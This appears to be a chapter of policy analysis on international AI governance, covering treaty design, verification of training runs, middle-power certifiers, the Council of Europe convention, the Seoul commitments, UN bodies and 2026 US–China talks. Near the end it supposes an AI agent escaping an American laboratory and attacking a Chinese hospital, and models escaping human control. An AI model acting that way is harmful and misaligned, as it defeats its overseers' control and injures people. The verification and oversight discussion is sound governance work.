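A government whose market is too small to influence a foreign developer can try to reach an agreement with that developer's own government. But states cannot outvote each other the way legislators can, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Negotiators also need approval at home, as in Putnam's two-level games, so one reluctant legislature can keep an important country out of the treaty.

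### Consensus or a club

Suppose three states are negotiating a rule for frontier AI. State A will accept a stringency of at most 2, B at most 5 and C at most 8. If all three must agree, the rule will have a stringency of 2. B and C could form a club without A and agree on 5, but A would then follow no rule.

| Arrangement | Rule in A | Rule in B | Rule in C | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
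| Consensus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Club of B and C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| The same club if A races ahead | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Consensus at 2, plus a club at 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The club looks better on average if each state has a third of the world's frontier development. If A has more than 60 per cent of it, the club's average, weighted by each state's share, falls below 2. The average is also the wrong measure for a danger that a single careless developer could cause, because the weakest rule then matters most, and consensus does better on that measure.

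The third row shows what can happen if A uses its freedom to race. B was willing to accept 5 when it expected A to be fairly cautious. If A starts taking B's customers or gaining a military lead, B may accept only 3. The average is then no higher than under consensus.

Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much each must change). George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that the most willing states should start alone and admit others later, because reluctant founders would keep the rules weak. Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes from requiring the same of every member. If members can accept different duties, as in the last row of the table, an agreement can be both broad and deep. However, once B and C have committed to 5, A may refuse even a rule of 2, because A already gets most of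 the benefit of their restraint.

Chesterman notes that human rights law, by contrast, began with commitments that were broad in participation but not as deep, and that its norms emerged over the twentieth century. AI negotiators may not have as long to develop norms.

Talks on autonomous weapons show how a consensus rule can stall negotiations. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, have discussed these weapons since 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman reports that progress has been halting, partly because states disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The states most able to deploy these weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits. If the example followed the same pattern, A would be the state with the most advanced AI, which is also the worst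 one to leave outside a club.

### Paying a reluctant state

B and C could offer A something in return for a stricter rule. Suppose that A would lose 6 points by moving from 2 to 5, and that B and C would each gain 4 from A's extra restraint. Together they gain 8, so they can fully compensate A and still be 2 points better off. If they split the compensation equally, each gives A 3 points and has a net gain of 1. But neither would give A the whole 6 alone, and each would like the other to provide the compensation. A also has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

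The Montreal Protocol used both payments and penalties. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Members also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join less attractive.

Finding something suitable to offer in return for restraint in AI is harder. Advanced chips are an obvious offer for the United States to make to China, but they would help China train the models that the agreement was meant to limit. They may also be worth less to China than they were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,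 Bessent says* (2026). Tariff cuts or support for medical research would not help China train those models.

### Verification as a condition for restraint

States will not accept burdensome restraint if they think others will cheat. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies, but the state loses 6 if the rival secretly continues. Without an agreement it gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival complies, the slowdown's expected value is 4p − 6(1 − p), so the state should agree only if p is at least 60 per cent.

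Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80 per cent of the time, early enough to cut the state's loss from 6 to 1. The state's average loss when the rival cheats falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, so it needs only 33 per cent confidence that the rival will comply. Inspection can make up for some of the missing trust, and it may also make the rival more likely to comply.

Inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets. If the state values the secrets it would reveal at 1, the confidence it needs to accept inspections rises from 33 to 50 per cent. A state that is 40 per cent confident would accept inspections that revealed no secrets but refuse these.

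Nuclear negotiators had the same problem in 1963. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check for underground tests, while the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both countries could detect from a distance any tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space, so their treaty banned those and left underground testing legal.

Large AI training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so a state may be able to find a rival's big data centres. It's much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of its training runs. Inspectors would also have to track who owns the chips. This system would work less well if new methods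 let developers train dangerous models on few chips.

### Middle powers as certifiers

A neutral certifier could limit the secrets an inspection reveals by examining a developer's records and telling the rival only whether the developer had complied. If this reduced the value of the secrets revealed from 1 to 0.25, the state in the example would need 37.5 per cent confidence to agree, so it would agree at 40 per cent.

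Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some middle powers could gain influence because AI systems are hard to inspect. Modern systems are so complex that even full access to a model may not show why it gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure procedures, which gives power to whoever runs them. When the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable countries that deal with both can mediate and certify.

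Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It was expected to make about 19 per cent of the world's semiconductors by 2025, and in 2024 it sold more than half of its chip exports to China. It is also an American ally. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.
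- Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects. It has published a framework for AI governance since 2019 and offers certification and audits that companies can use under several countries' rules.
- India tries to change what the talks are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it promoted development and inclusion alongside security.

This evidence is stronger for influence in general than for certification. South Korea's leverage came from chip factories, and India's came from its diplomatic position. Singapore comes closest to fitting the theory, but its audits of commercial AI fall far short of certifying that a superpower has stopped a secret training run. Tran accepts that three cases allow only an initial exploration and doesn't claim to offer a full causal theory.

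A certifier's leverage would also have limits. At 40 per cent confidence, the agreement in the example is worth only 0.15 more to the state than no agreement, so the certifier can't demand much in return. If several countries could do the work, the great powers could make them compete for the role. The certifier would also have to withstand pressure from both sides. South Korea, for example, depended on Washington's discretion for its waivers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

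### One institution or many

Many bodies already work on AI, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and technical standards organisations. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit when international law is split into separate, narrow agreements. Weaker states gain influence by forming coalitions and trading support on one issue for help on another. If one body handles AI safety and another handles access to computing power, poorer countries can't easily demand more access in return for supporting safety rules. A powerful state can also move a subject to another body if weaker members start winning.

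Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlapping institutions make it unclear which rules apply, so outcomes depend more on power than on law. Following many negotiations at once also takes lawyers and technical experts, and rich countries have more of both.

Weaker states can sometimes turn the same situation to their advantage. Developing countries did so when they took their objections to the WTO's patent rules to health and human-rights bodies. This works best if the new body decides by majority vote and its decisions affect what powerful states can do elsewhere, because a small country gains little from a resolution that the leading AI powers can ignore.

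In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central AI institution with a fragmented system. According to Schiff's summary in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), they found that a central body could concentrate political influence, lower costs and simplify participation, while separate bodies could respond better to particular needs and might be less vulnerable to failure or capture. Cihon and his colleagues also warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, since states might be stuck with it.

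Whether one body or several would work better may depend on the task. One body should probably track advanced chips, because a state could exploit gaps between several inspectorates. But several institutes can develop competing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a mistake by one of them need not mislead everyone.

### Why a strong state might choose a neutral body

Powerful states can often act without an international institution, and using one takes time and reduces their control. In Voeten's model, a superpower's ability to act alone helps it win other states' consent. In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Thompson asks why such a state would seek consent at all.

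He answers that approval from a neutral body gives others information. Foreign leaders want to know whether a powerful state has limited aims or will threaten them next. By accepting constraints on its actions, the state can signal that its aims are limited. Foreign voters know little about the details, so they use the body's endorsement to judge whether the action is justified. Both audiences learn more from a body with varied members than from a "coalition of the willing", whose members already agree with the state that assembled it.

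Suppose the United States wants to cut off chip supplies to a country that refuses safety inspections. Other governments think it is equally likely that the United States sincerely cares about safety or that it wants to protect its commercial lead. A group of close allies would approve either way, so their approval changes nobody's mind. A neutral body would approve 80 per cent of sincere requests and 20 per cent of insincere ones. If the neutral body approves, other governments should think there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States is sincere. They may then stop selling chips to the country too.

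The United States takes a risk by asking the neutral body, which would refuse one sincere request in five. A refusal would cut others' confidence to 20 per cent. Thompson describes the same trade-off, in which more neutral institutions offer larger political benefits but impose more constraints and make the outcome less predictable.

Thompson tests the theory on the Gulf War of 1990–91. He discusses only military intervention, though he thinks the logic also applies to economic and diplomatic coercion. Coercion through the Security Council would be of little use against China, which could veto any resolution. It might be more useful against smaller states that hosted unregulated data centres.

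### What international talks have produced

| Talks | Who could block | What they agreed | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | No single state formally, though negotiators sought consensus | Human-rights duties for public bodies, and a choice of measures for other companies | The treaty, for states that ratify it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, for itself | Published safety frameworks, and no models whose risks stay too high | Nothing in the pledge; some later laws |
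| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | A majority of the General Assembly | Expert reports and yearly discussions | No duties for AI developers |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Any permanent member could have vetoed a binding resolution | A briefing only | Nothing |
| US–China talks, September to November 2026 | Either government | A dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken understanding | No published means of enforcement |

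#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. They could not vote on adopting the text, but they had leverage because the members wanted their signatures.

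The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and several other governments wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to go further, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, the treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt national-security activities. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

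The convention is therefore broad but shallow for frontier developers. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. The states that join will review each other's progress, but no international regulator can fine a developer. The outcome fits Gilligan's point, because letting states choose different duties kept the United States in the talks and secured its signature, though signing didn't oblige it to ratify.

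UN members avoided a similar argument in their Global Digital Compact of 2024. Chesterman points out that states committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

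Companies' promises to publish frameworks held up better than their promises to pause. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and California has since made publication compulsory for large developers. But, as the pause game would predict, Anthropic later gave up its unconditional promise to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted competitor clauses.

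American and Chinese developers made the same promise, a breadth of agreement their governments have not matched. This was possible partly because no government had to ratify anything and no inspector would visit.

#### The United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel first met in July, according to Chesterman.

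The vote shows why weaker states like the Assembly and why powerful ones can tolerate losing there. The United States couldn't stop the panel, but the panel can't require American companies to do anything. Its reports could still matter if they changed what governments were willing to accept. Under consensus, the panel would have to persuade the government willing to accept the least. In the earlier example, raising A's limit from 2 to 3 raises the agreed rule to 3, but raising C's limit from 8 to 10 doesn't change the rule.

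The Security Council has much more legal power. It can bind every UN member, so it could impose a rule on state A without A's consent. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. A briefing can put a subject on governments' agenda, but it creates no duties. The Council cannot act without a bargain between the United States and China. If they agreed on limits and the other three permanent members did not object, the Council could extend those limits to all other countries.

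#### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November".

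Bessent later added that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

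Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a route, but the second might not. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

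Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but clearer understanding earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that wording.

The channel for reporting incidents is probably the most useful result, even without enforcement. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was an accident. They don't need to trust each other much to want such reports, although each may hesitate to admit an embarrassing failure. The channel would do less to slow a race, because it doesn't require either side to give anything up.

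Holding AI talks alongside trade talks lets the two sides exchange concessions across subjects, but it also exposes the AI talks to other disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, though the Chinese account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written text defining "major military actions" would be a modest advance, and an agreement to let outsiders inspect data centres would be a much larger one.

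### Does a slowdown need an international agreement?

Many people who want slower AI development think only an international venue could sustain it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A country that slows down alone will eventually fall behind rivals that continue.
2. Developers in more than one country could build the most capable systems.
3. No country's own rules can bind developers everywhere.
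4. A country will abandon a slowdown when it expects to fall behind.

They conclude that a lasting slowdown requires an agreement between countries, made and enforced in an international venue.

The first premise allows for a temporary slowdown. If American developers were eight months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 16 months. The lead may be longer if Bessent is right that China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". But he was defending the administration's chip policy when he said this, and better software can partly make up for worse chips.

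The third premise is true, but one country can still slow developers elsewhere. American export controls restrict the supply of chips to China without China's consent. They also encourage China to make its own chips, so the United States may lose this leverage.

The fourth premise depends on what governments fear most. A government that thought the next generation of models was likely to escape human control would have a reason to stop even if its rivals continued. Most governments do not seem that worried, so the premise is a reasonable guess about their behaviour today.

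Even if all four premises hold, the countries might not need a treaty or a new institution. Each could pass a law that limits its developers only while the other country does the same. They would need a reliable way to check each other's compliance, which is the hardest thing to arrange without a common body or a certifier. So the argument is strong for a slowdown lasting years, but weaker for one lasting months.

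The main objection is that waiting for an international agreement gives governments an excuse to do nothing at home, perhaps for a very long time. VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War. If he is right, a new institution might come only after the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says "it can't wait until 2027".

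Supporters of the international route can reply that a long slowdown in one country might let less careful developers take the lead. China would also have less reason to make concessions in return for restraint that the United States had already shown. These are good arguments against an indefinite pause in one country, but they don't justify delaying safety tests, better security or incident reports, which reduce risk even if other countries don't copy them.

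Congress could also pass a law now that would slow American developers only after inspectors confirmed that China was slowing too. That would preserve American leverage and make the American offer more credible. The government would still have to learn how to inspect its own developers. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" recognised this when they asked the government to help develop the tools before they were needed.
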